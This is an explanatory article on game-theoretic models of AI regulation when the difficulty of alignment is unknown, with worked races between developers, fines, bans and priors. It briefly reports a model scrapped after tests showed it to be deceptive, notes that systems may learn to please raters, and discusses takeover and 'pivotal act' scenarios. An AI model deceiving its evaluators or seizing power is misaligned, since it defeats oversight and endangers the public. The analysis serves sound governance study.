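# Game-theoretic models of AI regulation when the difficulty of alignment is unknown

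## What do these models describe, and what would make regulation futile?

Game-theoretic models of AI regulation are small mathematical models of a contest between companies that build advanced AI and a public authority that may restrain them. Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each model specifies the players, the choices open to each, and what every combination of choices is worth to them. Analysts then work out what self-interested players would do. Economists and political scientists have long studied pollution limits and arms control this way. In the AI models, alignment means making a very capable system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Nobody, including the companies, knows the alignment difficulty, which is how much work and time this takes.

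### Players and moves

The smallest useful model has one regulator and two developers. The regulator may represent a national agency or a group of states acting under a treaty. The first developer to build AI capable of causing a catastrophe gains money or power. Each developer chooses between Safe, which means doing the safety work and finishing later, and Fast, which means skipping it and finishing sooner. Real companies can vary how much care they take, and some models allow for that, but two choices are enough to show the conflict between safety and speed.

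The game starts with an alignment difficulty that no player observes. The regulator announces a rule or leaves the developers alone. The developers see the regulator's decision and choose how much care to take, each without seeing the other's choice. Then one of them finishes, and the probability of a catastrophe depends on the alignment difficulty and the care the developers took.

### How hard alignment might be

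Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by the developer of the Claude models, describes three scenarios for how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

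*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) divides the range of difficulty more finely, building on a sketch by Chris Olah of Anthropic. It defines each level by the technique that would be enough to align "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change how the world runs. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, groups the levels into easy, medium and hard, which correspond to the three cases in the right-hand column.

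| Level | What would be enough | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training and instructions | Easy |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate outputs, and training favours what they rate highly | Easy |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: feedback from an AI system supplements the human ratings | Easy |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI systems help people supervise work that people cannot check unaided | Middle |
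| 5 | Scalable oversight, with AI systems also researching better oversight | Middle |
| 6 | Oversight with interpretability tools, which inspect a system's internal workings | Middle |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises | Middle |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how systems generalise from training | Hard |
| 9 | A new approach to AI in place of deep learning | Hard |
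| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible in principle | Hard |

Above level 3 of the scale, good behaviour is no longer good evidence that a system is aligned, because a system that earns perfect ratings has probably learned to please its raters rather than to do what they want. Above level 7, systems gain abilities so suddenly that methods tested on weaker ones fail. The levels are ranked but not evenly spaced, and Martin suspects large jumps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. One commenter, johnswentworth, disputed the ranking, arguing that human feedback directly rewards deception, and would have put the level 7 experiments fourth. Martin replied to another critic that the scale is more useful for orienting people in strategy and governance than for "carving up reality".

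The models need only the three cases. In the easy case, almost any effort succeeds. In the middle case, careful work succeeds and hasty work often fails. In the hard case, even careful work mostly fails in the time available. Sorting the scale's levels into these cases therefore requires an assumption about the timeline, the time left until someone builds AI capable of catastrophe. The scale ranks techniques, but the models need the probability of catastrophe for a given amount of safety work, which depends on the time available. A level 6 problem might be a middle case for developers with thirty years and a hard one for developers with two.

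### Priors, and why the evidence has not settled them

A prior is the set of probabilities a player assigns to the cases before learning more. For example, a driver who hears a new rattle under her car might think it 70% likely that the cause is harmless, 25% likely that a part is worn, and 5% likely that something is about to break. If the chance of a breakdown on a long drive is 0%, 10% and 60% in those three cases, her overall risk is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 5.5%. More than half of that risk comes from the case she thinks least likely.

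The models compute the chance of catastrophe in the same way, once for each combination of choices:

P(catastrophe) = p(easy) × r(easy) + p(middle) × r(middle) + p(hard) × r(hard)

Each p is the prior probability of a case, and each r is the risk in that case given how much care the developers took. A rule can lower the r terms by changing what developers do, but it cannot make alignment easier by decree.

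People who work on AI alignment hold very different priors about how difficult it is. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes four of them. In its account, many AI companies put most of their probability on low levels of difficulty and keep some for an extremely hard problem. Many safety and evaluation organisations spread theirs more widely. Advocates of a pause in AI development put most of theirs on the highest levels, and some researchers' priors have two separate peaks.

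Recent estimates are no closer together. In January 2026, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). The two figures concern different events under different assumptions, so they may conflict less than they seem. In December 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought that safe AI was possible but would not come without regulation, Transformer reported. By autumn 2026, he was the source for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

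Tests of current systems have only partly narrowed the range. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub (2025), explains why in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considers most current models "pretty well aligned", but people can still read and check what these models do, and the hard problem is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that training a model to predict text would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. He lowered the figure to 1–5% after later models provided evidence on that point. The danger he had rated highest, at 20–25%, comes from training systems to pursue results in the world over long periods. Developers had done little such training by late 2025, so he had almost no evidence about that danger.

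Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If we would see well-behaved systems today whether alignment is easy or hard, seeing them doesn't change the odds between the two. Bad behaviour is more informative, but only to a degree. The Information reported that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive. That is evidence against the lowest levels of difficulty, but it does much less to distinguish the middle case from the hard one, since testers could catch a deceptive model in either.

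### Payoffs, equilibria and two kinds of race

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. If a commuter takes a slower train because she can read on it, that train has the higher payoff for her. A developer's payoff includes the prize for winning and its own share of the harm from any disaster, though most of that harm would fall on other people.

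An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. In Britain everyone drives on the left, and a driver who switched sides alone would risk a collision. Driving on the right is an equilibrium in France for the same reason. Some equilibria persist even though they are bad for everyone involved.

Two bakeries on one street illustrate a bad equilibrium. Each decides whether to open on Sundays. If both close, both get a day off and sell the same amount of bread during the week, which is worth 3 to each. If only one opens, it takes customers from its rival and gets 4, while the rival gets 1. If both open, they share the same customers over a longer week and get 2 each. Each bakery does better by opening whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival closes and 2 instead of 1 if its rival opens. So both open, and both are worse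 off than if they had both closed. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected than if both did.

Now suppose the neighbourhood dislikes it when only one bakery opens on Sunday, and some of that bakery's regulars start shopping elsewhere during the week. Opening alone then brings only 2.5. A bakery that expects its rival to close now prefers to close too, while one that expects its rival to open still prefers to open. The game is now a Stag Hunt with two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual restraint.

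| What happens on Sunday | Payoff to a bakery in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Payoff to a bakery in the Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both close | 3 | 3 |
| It opens alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| It closes alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both open | 2 | 2 |

The table also describes two developers if closing stands for Safe and opening for Fast. The games differ in only one number, which changes what a rule has to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each bakery gains by breaking a promise to close, so a promise isn't enough and the rule has to change the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, the rule only has to make each bakery confident that the other will close.

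### A regulator that moves first

The regulator is like a town council that sets a parking charge, after which drivers decide where to park. A high charge may fill the side streets with cars, so a careful council works out how drivers would respond to each possible charge and picks the one with the best result after they have responded. This is a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

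*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models AI regulation as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm chooses a strategy π, which covers everything from research to deployment and determines how its AI scores, μ(π), on six dimensions: performance, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and security. The regulator chooses rules ω, which impose a cost c(μ, ω) on the firm. The firm maximises its return, J(μ(π), c(μ, ω)), and the regulator minimises a loss from the risks of AI, L(μ(π), ω). If the regulator moves first, it finds the firm's best reply, π*(ω), to every possible ω, then picks the ω that minimises L(μ(π*(ω)), ω).

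Citing earlier work, Zhang and colleagues note that the player who moves first, the leader, does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves. This result assumes that a follower with two equally good replies picks the one the leader prefers. It also requires the leader to stick to its choice. For example, a council that sets parking fines has not really moved first if everyone expects it to cancel them.

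In the framework, whether the regulator or the firms move first depends on the application. For ordinary commercial uses, such as shopping recommendations, Zhang and colleagues would let firms move first and have the regulator respond, because mistakes there do little harm and regulators are bad at predicting new technology. They want the regulator to move first in medicine, finance, autonomous driving and military uses, and for any system above some capability threshold, because errors in these cases can be irreversible and firms do not bear all of the harm.

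The framework is an incomplete model of an AI race. It has a regulator but only one firm, and it leaves adding more firms to future work. It also omits alignment difficulty and does not give its functions the numerical values needed to compute an equilibrium. Race models such as that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman include several developers but no regulator.

### Four verdicts on a rule

Suppose a town requires bakeries to close on Sundays so that residents can have a quiet morning. The law works if the street becomes quiet and residents value the quiet more than fresh bread. If they value the bread more, the law reduces noise but leaves them worse off. The law is futile if the noise stays the same, and it backfires if customers now drive past residents' homes to a shop further away, making the morning louder than before.

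Let R₀ be the probability of an AI catastrophe without a given rule, R₁ the probability with it, D the damage a catastrophe would do, and C the cost of the rule, including any delay to the benefits of AI.

- The rule works if (R₀ − R₁) × D is greater than C.
- It reduces risk by less than it costs if R₁ is clearly below R₀ but (R₀ − R₁) × D is smaller than C.
- It is futile if R₁ and R₀ are almost equal.
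- It backfires if R₁ is greater than R₀.

A rule can be futile for two reasons. Developers may break it and pay the fine, in which case a larger fine might help. Or they may obey it and the harm may continue anyway, in which case no fine will help. The second kind of futility arises in AI whenever Safe and Fast carry nearly the same danger, because moving developers from Fast to Safe then barely reduces the danger.

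Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on mandatory disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, makes a similar distinction. It warns of "regulatory mismatch", where a regime fails to remedy the risk in question, and "value conflict", where it clashes with other societal goals. A mismatched rule is futile in the sense used here, while a value conflict adds to C.

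A finding that regulation works or fails applies only to a particular instrument at a particular strength. In the bakeries' Prisoner's Dilemma, opening on Sunday always brings 1 more than closing. A fine of 0.5 therefore changes nothing, while a fine of 1.5, if the town collects it, makes both bakeries close. If the law binds only one bakery, that bakery closes and gets 1, and its rival opens and gets 4. Instruments for regulating AI also differ in which part of the game they act on. A safety standard is meant to make Safe compulsory, and a fine lowers the payoff of Fast. A speed limit restricts how quickly developers may advance, whatever care they take. A ban prohibits building the system, whether developers would choose Safe or Fast. Any of these can fail where another succeeds, so regulating AI is futile only if all of them fail.

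### What a model can settle

A model can show which assumptions a conclusion needs. In the bakery example, whether trust is enough or a penalty is needed depends on whether opening alone pays more than 3. Two people who disagree about a Sunday law can use the table to see that their disagreement is about that number. They still have to look at the bakeries' accounts to find out what it is.

No such accounts exist for AI. Zhang and colleagues concede that theoretical models simplify in order to stay solvable, miss much of the real world's complexity and are hard to check against it. Historical data would help less than one might hope, because people change their behaviour when the rules change, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

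The probability of catastrophe and the amount by which care reduces it are therefore assumptions in these models. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, has written that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. That figure is his own judgement, but if he is right, Safe is much less risky than Fast, and a rule that changes conduct could remove a lot of danger. A model can then be used to calculate how much a given rule would achieve.

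## When does regulation help if the difficulty is known?

Suppose the regulator and the developers all know which of the three cases they are in. This sets aside the hardest part of the problem and leaves a game small enough to solve by hand. The numbers in the game are illustrative round figures, chosen to keep the three cases clearly distinct and not based on measurements.

### Two developers and one prize

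Two developers are in a race, and each chooses Safe or Fast. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If they choose differently, the Fast developer wins. The winner's system may then cause a catastrophe, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer loses 2. The probability of a catastrophe depends on the alignment difficulty and the winner's choice.

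| Case | Chance of catastrophe if the winner chose Fast | If the winner chose Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1% |
| Middle | 20% | 5% |
| Hard | 92% | 91% |

In the middle case, two Safe developers face a 5% chance of catastrophe, so each expects a payoff of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 2, or 0.375. If one switches to Fast, it is sure to win, but the risk rises to 20%, so it expects 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 2, or 0.4. Its Safe rival has no chance of the prize but still suffers any catastrophe, so it expects −0.4. If both choose Fast, each expects 0.80 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 2, which is 0. The same arithmetic gives the payoffs in the other two cases.

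| What happens | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer chooses Fast against a Safe rival | 0.94 | 0.4 | −1.76 |
| Both choose Safe | 0.475 | 0.375 | −1.775 |
| Both choose Fast | 0.45 | 0 | −1.80 |
| A developer chooses Safe against a Fast rival | −0.04 | −0.4 | −1.84 |

Payoffs fall from top to bottom in every column, so all three cases are Prisoner's Dilemmas and both developers choose Fast. (The game gives them no option of not building at all, which matters most in the hard case, where every payoff is far below zero.)

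Developers have the most to gain from a common rule in the middle case, where each would be 0.375 better off if both were careful. In the easy and hard cases the difference is only 0.025, because Fast does little harm in the easy case and Safe does little good in the hard one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a similar race, and Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a company's call for industry-wide rules need not be purely public-spirited. Common limits also relieve the company of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

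The middle case is barely a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a Safe rival, the payoff is 0.4 for playing Fast and 0.375 for playing Safe. If Fast carried a 21% risk instead of 20%, its payoff would fall to 0.37 and the game would become a Stag Hunt, in which a developer that expected its rival to play Safe would play Safe too.

### What a fine changes

Suppose the regulator can fine any developer that chooses Fast, and collects the money before anyone knows how the system turns out. Developers care about the expected fine, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the regulator manages to impose a penalty of 0.8 half the time, the expected fine is 0.4.

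| Case | Expected fine at which mutual Safe becomes an equilibrium | Expected fine above which Safe is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.465 | 0.49 |
| Middle | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| Hard | 0.015 | 0.04 |

Each case has two thresholds because the gain from choosing Fast depends on the rival's choice. In the middle case, a developer with a Safe rival can guarantee itself a win by switching to Fast, but this raises the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 20%. The developer's own expected loss from the added risk nearly cancels the gain, and a fine of 0.025 cancels the rest. If the rival is Fast, choosing Safe lets the rival win and leaves the risk at 20%, so the developer only loses its half share of the prize. That share is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so only a fine above 0.4 will make the developer choose Safe.

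An expected fine of 0.1 falls between these two thresholds. Mutual Safe still gives each developer 0.375, and choosing Fast against a Safe rival now gives 0.3, so two careful developers stay careful. But if both choose Fast, each gets −0.1, while a developer that switched to Safe alone would get −0.4, so two developers that are already racing keep racing and pay the fine. The game is now a Stag Hunt, in which mutual safety is possible but not guaranteed. With a fine of 0.5, a developer does better by choosing Safe whatever its rival does. Even against a Fast rival, it gets −0.4 from Safe and −0.5 from Fast. Mutual Safe is therefore the only equilibrium.

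The thresholds depend on f, the chance of catastrophe if a Fast developer wins, and s, the chance if a Safe one does. Mutual Safe becomes an equilibrium when the fine reaches 0.5 − 3f + 2.5s, and Safe becomes the best choice regardless of what others do when it reaches (1 − f) / 2. These thresholds are 2.5 × (f − s) apart, so the range of fines in which the outcome depends on trust is widest where Safe development lowers the chance of catastrophe most, as in the middle case.

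In the hard case, a fine of 0.05 is enough to make both developers careful, because they have only an 8% chance of enjoying the prize and give up almost nothing by slowing down. But their added care also achieves almost nothing in that case. In the easy case, the fine has to be nearly half the prize to change their behavior.

### The regulator's best choice

The regulator acts for society. Success counts as 0, a catastrophe as −20, and a world in which nobody builds the system as −5, because people miss its benefits. Enforcing any rule subtracts 0.3 from the total. The two developers together bear only 4 of the 20 lost in a catastrophe, so their choices differ from the ones society would make for them. *An economic model for AI governance*, the first part of an online series, distinguishes how interests can diverge between an AI system and the company that runs it from how they can diverge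 between that company and the public. Alignment difficulty describes the first gap, while regulation acts on the second.

The regulator has three options. It can do nothing, and both developers choose Fast. It can impose a safety rule, here an expected fine of 0.5, which makes both choose Safe in every case. Or it can ban the system, and nobody builds it.

| Regulator's choice | Easy | Middle | Hard |
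|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −0.4 | −4 | −18.4 |
| Safety rule | −0.5 | −1.3 | −18.5 |
| Ban | −5.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 |

In the middle case, the safety rule cuts the expected loss from catastrophe from 4 to 1. Society gains 2.7 after the cost of enforcement.

The safety rule makes society 0.1 worse off in both the easy and hard cases. In the easy case, it halves an already small risk, from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth 0.2, but enforcement costs 0.3. In the hard case, the rule also lowers the risk by one percentage point, but this leaves a 91% chance of catastrophe, and a larger fine would not fix that. If enforcement cost 0.1 instead, the rule would leave society slightly better off than no rule in both cases, but society's payoff in the hard case would still be −18.3.

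A ban leaves society at −5.3 in the hard case, far better than either alternative. So regulation can still help there, even though a safety standard is futile. A safety standard is worth imposing if care removes more than 1.5 percentage points of risk. A ban beats the safety standard if the risk that remains after careful work is above 25%, and it beats doing nothing if the risk from Fast is above 26.5%. Evidence that careful work hardly reduces the danger therefore counts against a safety standard, but it supports a ban if the danger is also high.

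In the hard case, a ban remains better than doing nothing until enforcing it costs 13.4, over forty times as much as the safety rule. But this result depends on a world without advanced AI being much better than a catastrophe. Someone who valued that world at −19 instead of −5, perhaps because a permanent ban would forfeit most of what humanity could achieve, would prefer to take the 8% chance.

### A dangerous race and a hard one

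The hard case assumes both that Fast is very dangerous and that Safe is hardly any better, but one can hold without the other. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company whose computing power (compute) is divided among capability research, safety research and paying customers. A regulator sets the division, within limits on how much service customers lose and how late new capabilities arrive. In one scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, lowers the chance to 51%. In a milder scenario, the same policy lowers it from 25% to 14%.

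If we put those figures into the regulator's payoffs above and leave aside the services that customers lose, the 75% scenario gives −15 with no rule, −10.5 with the safety rule and −5.3 with a ban. The safety rule is much better than no rule, but a ban is better still. In the 25% scenario, the safety rule is best, at −3.1, compared with −5 for no rule and −5.3 for a ban.

The safety rule does so much more here because safety knowledge in Gan's model reduces the danger proportionally. In both scenarios the policy roughly halves the accumulated hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. The hard case of the worked game instead assumes that further safety work has almost no effect. Gan's percentages are based on judgements about risk rather than data, so they cannot show which assumption is right. They do show that a safety standard can help even when the chance of catastrophe is high.

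No published model seems to match the worked game exactly, with its three known levels of difficulty and a regulator. The closest is probably the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose how fast to develop, from zero up to a maximum speed, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time, and the risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. Each firm earns profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, rather than competing for a single prize. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

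Fudenberg and Koh also find three regions. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but pacing, which means holding development back to let safety catch up, is not. When the risk is intermediate, both are equilibria. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In the worked game, by contrast, developers race even in the hard case, where care fails. The results differ because a firm that stays at the threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model runs no risk, however dangerous racing may be. Their high-risk region therefore resembles a middle case in which care matters enormously.

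The worked game shows the same trend if the risk from Fast rises while the risk from Safe stays at 5%. Once the risk from Fast passes about 21%, mutual Safe becomes an equilibrium without any fine, as in the intermediate region. It is never the only equilibrium, because a developer that plays Safe against a Fast rival loses the race without reducing the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, so a firm that pauses can count on its rival also wanting to avoid disaster.

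### When developers choose how much safety to buy

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy compute at a price r and divide it between safety and performance. If a developer spends x on safety and y on performance, it gets

p = B × y^β

s = A × x^α / p^θ

Here p is performance, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance. The letter s now stands for the odds of avoiding disaster, so a 95% chance of a safe outcome is odds of 19 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. A represents alignment difficulty, with a higher A meaning that safety costs less. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with spending, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The winner gets 1, the losers get 0, and a disaster reduces every developer's payoff by d. In one version of the model, only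 the winner can cause a disaster. When d is 2, that version has the same payoffs as the worked game, minus the cost of compute.

In the other version, any developer can cause a disaster that hurts all of them, so safety is a public good that, like street lighting, benefits everyone equally whoever pays for it. Suppose two equally matched developers each have a 90% chance of not causing a disaster, which gives an 81% chance that neither does. If one of them raised its own chance to 95%, the joint chance would rise to 85.5%. With the prize and losses of the worked game, that improvement is worth 0.1125 to each developer, 0.225 to the pair and 0.9 to society. But a developer will pay for it only if it costs less than 0.1125. Each would rather free-ride on the other's safety spending, so both end up with too little safety.

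*Safety and performance with competing managers*, a later part of the same online series, gives an example with two invented companies, ShallowMind and ClosedAI. A risky action triples a company's payoff but adds a one-in-two chance that everyone gets nothing. If both companies play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, it gets 1.5 on average and the other gets 0.5. If both take it, each averages 0.75. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and the proposed remedy is for regulators to enforce contracts that both companies would like to sign but neither would keep without enforcement.

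Performance has the opposite effect on a rival, since every gain by one developer reduces the other's chance of winning the prize. According to the series, when safety becomes cheaper, developers buy more of it but also put part of the savings into performance, so easier alignment makes the race less safe than the technical improvement alone would make it. When performance becomes cheaper, they buy more performance, and safety does not change.

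Competition can also lead firms to release systems at the wrong time. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first leads firms to deploy too early, even when firms maximising their joint profit would choose what is best for society. Firms can also deploy too late, when they wait for rivals to do the experimenting for them.

Restraint is harder to sustain with more developers. In the middle case of the worked game, a lone Fast developer gains 0.025 over mutual restraint when it has one rival and 0.31 when it has four, because it then avoids splitting the prize five ways. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, which raises the risk from the system that is eventually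 built. In the same model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down. The worked game partly reflects this, since in the middle case a developer gains 0.4 by choosing Fast against a Fast rival but only 0.025 against a Safe one. With only two choices, the developer still picks Fast for the smaller gain, but one that could choose intermediate speeds would slow down.

A continuous model can include policies that the two-choice game leaves out, such as a tax on compute. Jensen and colleagues find that raising the price of compute makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of values but did not prove it. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the odds fall by about 16%, because the extra performance adds more risk than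 the extra safety spending removes. A tax that shrinks both budgets then makes the system safer. With θ at 0.5, the odds rise by about 19% and the same tax makes the system more dangerous, so a tax on compute cannot simply replace a fine on Fast. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that extra resources per firm can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms are competing.

The difference between the two versions of Jensen and colleagues' model also matters in the worked game. Suppose the loser also finishes its system, which is as likely to cause a catastrophe as if it had won. The middle case remains a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the fine needed to make Safe a developer's best choice whatever its rival does drops from 0.4 to 0.08, because a careful developer now reduces the danger even when its rival is careless. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, says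 that mutual restraint may be the only equilibrium if a loser's misaligned system can also bring doom. In the worked game, this happens when the risk from Fast exceeds 24% and the risk from Safe stays at 5%.

The regulator's results also change. In the middle case, the safety rule now gains 4.95 instead of 2.7. In the hard case, it remains futile. In the easy case, it goes from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of just over 0.09, so the conclusion that regulation does harm in that case depends on the assumption that only the winner is dangerous.

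### Developers who skip even the easy work

The easy-case verdict is also weak because the game contains only two developers, and even when almost any effort would align an AI, somebody still has to make that effort. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, an essay posted on online forums in August 2023, argues that one aligned AI protects nobody unless something stops everyone else from building an unaligned one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had proposed that the first aligned system should perform a "pivotal act", with melting all the world's AI chips as the toy example, but the leading companies did not appear to be planning one. The essay concludes that the world would need lasting global rules on hardware or data to keep careless developers away from the technology, whether or not the leading companies solved alignment.

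*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives reasons to doubt that a pivotal act would make up for a lack of regulation. The people in charge of an aligned system might not dare to attempt one, and a weak attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war. Self-improving systems might then spread until one caused a disaster.

Even a small reduction in the risk from other developers can change the result. The safety rule falls short by 0.1 in the easy case, and it would make up that shortfall if it also prevented half a percentage point of catastrophe risk from other developers. Small risks also accumulate. If careless developers carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance over twenty years is about 18%.

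But a rule for two known companies would not reach these developers. A rule that did would have to cover anyone with enough hardware, perhaps indefinitely, and would cost far more than 0.3. At a cost of 2, it would have to reduce risk by ten percentage points to be worthwhile. One commenter on the 2023 essay thought the cost might be even higher, since a state strong enough to prevent unauthorised AI permanently could use the same powers against its own citizens. The author expected democracy and free expression to survive, though some industries and researchers would lose freedoms, as happens under many other laws.

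Another commenter rejected the premise that aligned AI cannot protect people from later, misaligned systems. The commenter argued that an aligned system able to do research and run industry and security forces would gain so many more resources than any latecomer that none could threaten it. On this view, a permanent ban is necessary only if alignment has failed. The author replied that most people would want to restrict such a system before it grew that powerful, and that an AI might become able to take over the world before any AI could build defences on that scale. They disagree about how much danger latecomers would pose to a world that already has aligned AI. If the risk is close to zero, the conclusion about the easy case still holds. If it is several percentage points, even a burdensome rule could be worth having when alignment is easy.

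## What changes when nobody knows the difficulty?

So far, every player in the worked game has known which of the three cases they were in. In this section, none of them knows, and the regulator and both developers share a prior of 50% for the easy case, 30% for the middle case and 20% for the hard case. These weights, like the payoffs, are illustrative.

### Racing on the average

Under this prior, a Fast winner causes a catastrophe with probability 0.50 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% + 0.20 × 92% = 25.4%, and a Safe winner does so with probability 20.2%. A developer that cares only about its average payoff can treat these two numbers as known risks.

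| What happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A developer chooses Fast against a Safe rival | 0.238 |
| Both choose Safe | −0.005 |
| Both choose Fast | −0.135 |
| A developer chooses Safe against a Fast rival | −0.508 |

The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both developers race. A developer facing a Safe rival gains 0.243 by switching to Fast, nearly ten times what it would gain if it knew it was in the middle case.

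Developers are tempted to race mostly because alignment might be easy, but racing does most of its damage if alignment is moderately difficult. The easy case accounts for 0.2325 of the 0.243 incentive to race, because a developer that races in that case raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100% and will almost certainly survive to enjoy the prize. The easy case accounts for only half a point of the 5.2 percentage points of risk that Fast adds, while the middle case accounts for 4.5.

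An expected fine of 0.243 now makes mutual Safe an equilibrium, and one above 0.373 makes Safe the better choice whatever the rival does. The safety rule's expected fine of 0.5 still exceeds both thresholds.

### What the regulator should do

| Regulator's choice | Average result for society |
|---|---|
| No rule | −5.08 |
| Safety rule | −4.34 |
| Ban | −5.30 |

The safety rule is the best choice, even though there is a 70% chance that it will waste a small amount of money. Society loses 0.1 if the regulator imposes the rule in the easy or the hard case, but 2.7 if the regulator leaves it out in the middle case. If the regulator can choose only between the safety rule and no rule, the safety rule is better as long as the middle case is more than about 3.6% likely.

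A ban is a much bigger bet. Compared with the safety rule, it lowers social welfare by 4.8 in the easy case and 4 in the middle case, and raises it by 13.2 in the hard case. If we raise the probability of the hard case and keep the other two in a ratio of five to three, the ban gives higher expected welfare than the safety rule once that probability passes about 25%. The prior assumed here is only about five percentage points below that.

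People with very different priors can therefore agree on the safety rule and still disagree about a ban. Suppose an optimist assigns probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% to the easy, middle and hard cases, and a pessimist assigns 10%, 20% and 70%. Both prefer the safety rule to no rule, and both value a ban at −5.3. But the optimist values the safety rule at −1.52 and so thinks a ban would be far worse, while the pessimist values the rule at −13.26 and thinks a ban would be far better.

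Some alignment researchers think alignment is probably either easy or hard, with little chance of anything in between. If the probabilities are 70% easy, 3% middle and 27% hard, all three options score within 0.1 of one another, and the safety rule comes last. Someone with that prior has little reason to choose the safety rule and is almost indifferent between banning advanced AI and leaving it unregulated.

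### The value of finding out

Suppose the regulator could learn the difficulty of alignment before anyone builds the system. The value of that information is the result the regulator expects if it learns the difficulty before choosing, minus the result it expects if it chooses now.

If the safety rule were the only instrument, a regulator that knew the difficulty would impose it only in the middle case. Society's expected payoff would rise from −4.34 to −4.27, so the information would be worth 0.07. If the regulator could also ban the system, it would do nothing in the easy case, impose the safety rule in the middle case and ban the system in the hard case. Society's expected payoff would then be −1.65, and the same information would be worth 2.69.

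The difference arises because information is worth something only if it changes a decision. Without a ban, the regulator can use its knowledge only to drop the safety rule where the rule is useless, which saves 0.1 with a probability of 70%. With a ban available, learning that alignment is hard saves 13.2 with a probability of 20%, or 2.64 on average. Dropping the rule in the easy case adds the remaining 0.05. A regulator that cannot stop development therefore has little reason to pay for research into how hard alignment is, at least for its own use.

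A test that showed only whether alignment is hard would still be worth 2.64, while one that showed only whether it is easy would be worth 1.49. If the second test showed that alignment is not easy, the regulator would put 60% on the middle case and 40% on the hard case. It would then ban the system, although the safety rule would have been better more often than not. Testers who catch a deceptive model, as OpenAI's testers reportedly did, get roughly this sort of evidence that alignment is not easy.

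### When developers know more than the regulator

Developers work with these systems every day, so they may know the difficulty when the regulator has only the prior. The regulator can then set a fine that makes use of their knowledge without asking them for it. At an expected fine just above 0.4, Safe is a developer's best choice in the middle and hard cases, whatever its rival does. In the easy case, even sustaining mutual Safe takes an expected fine of at least 0.465, so both developers choose Fast and pay the fine, and the risk is 2% instead of 1%.

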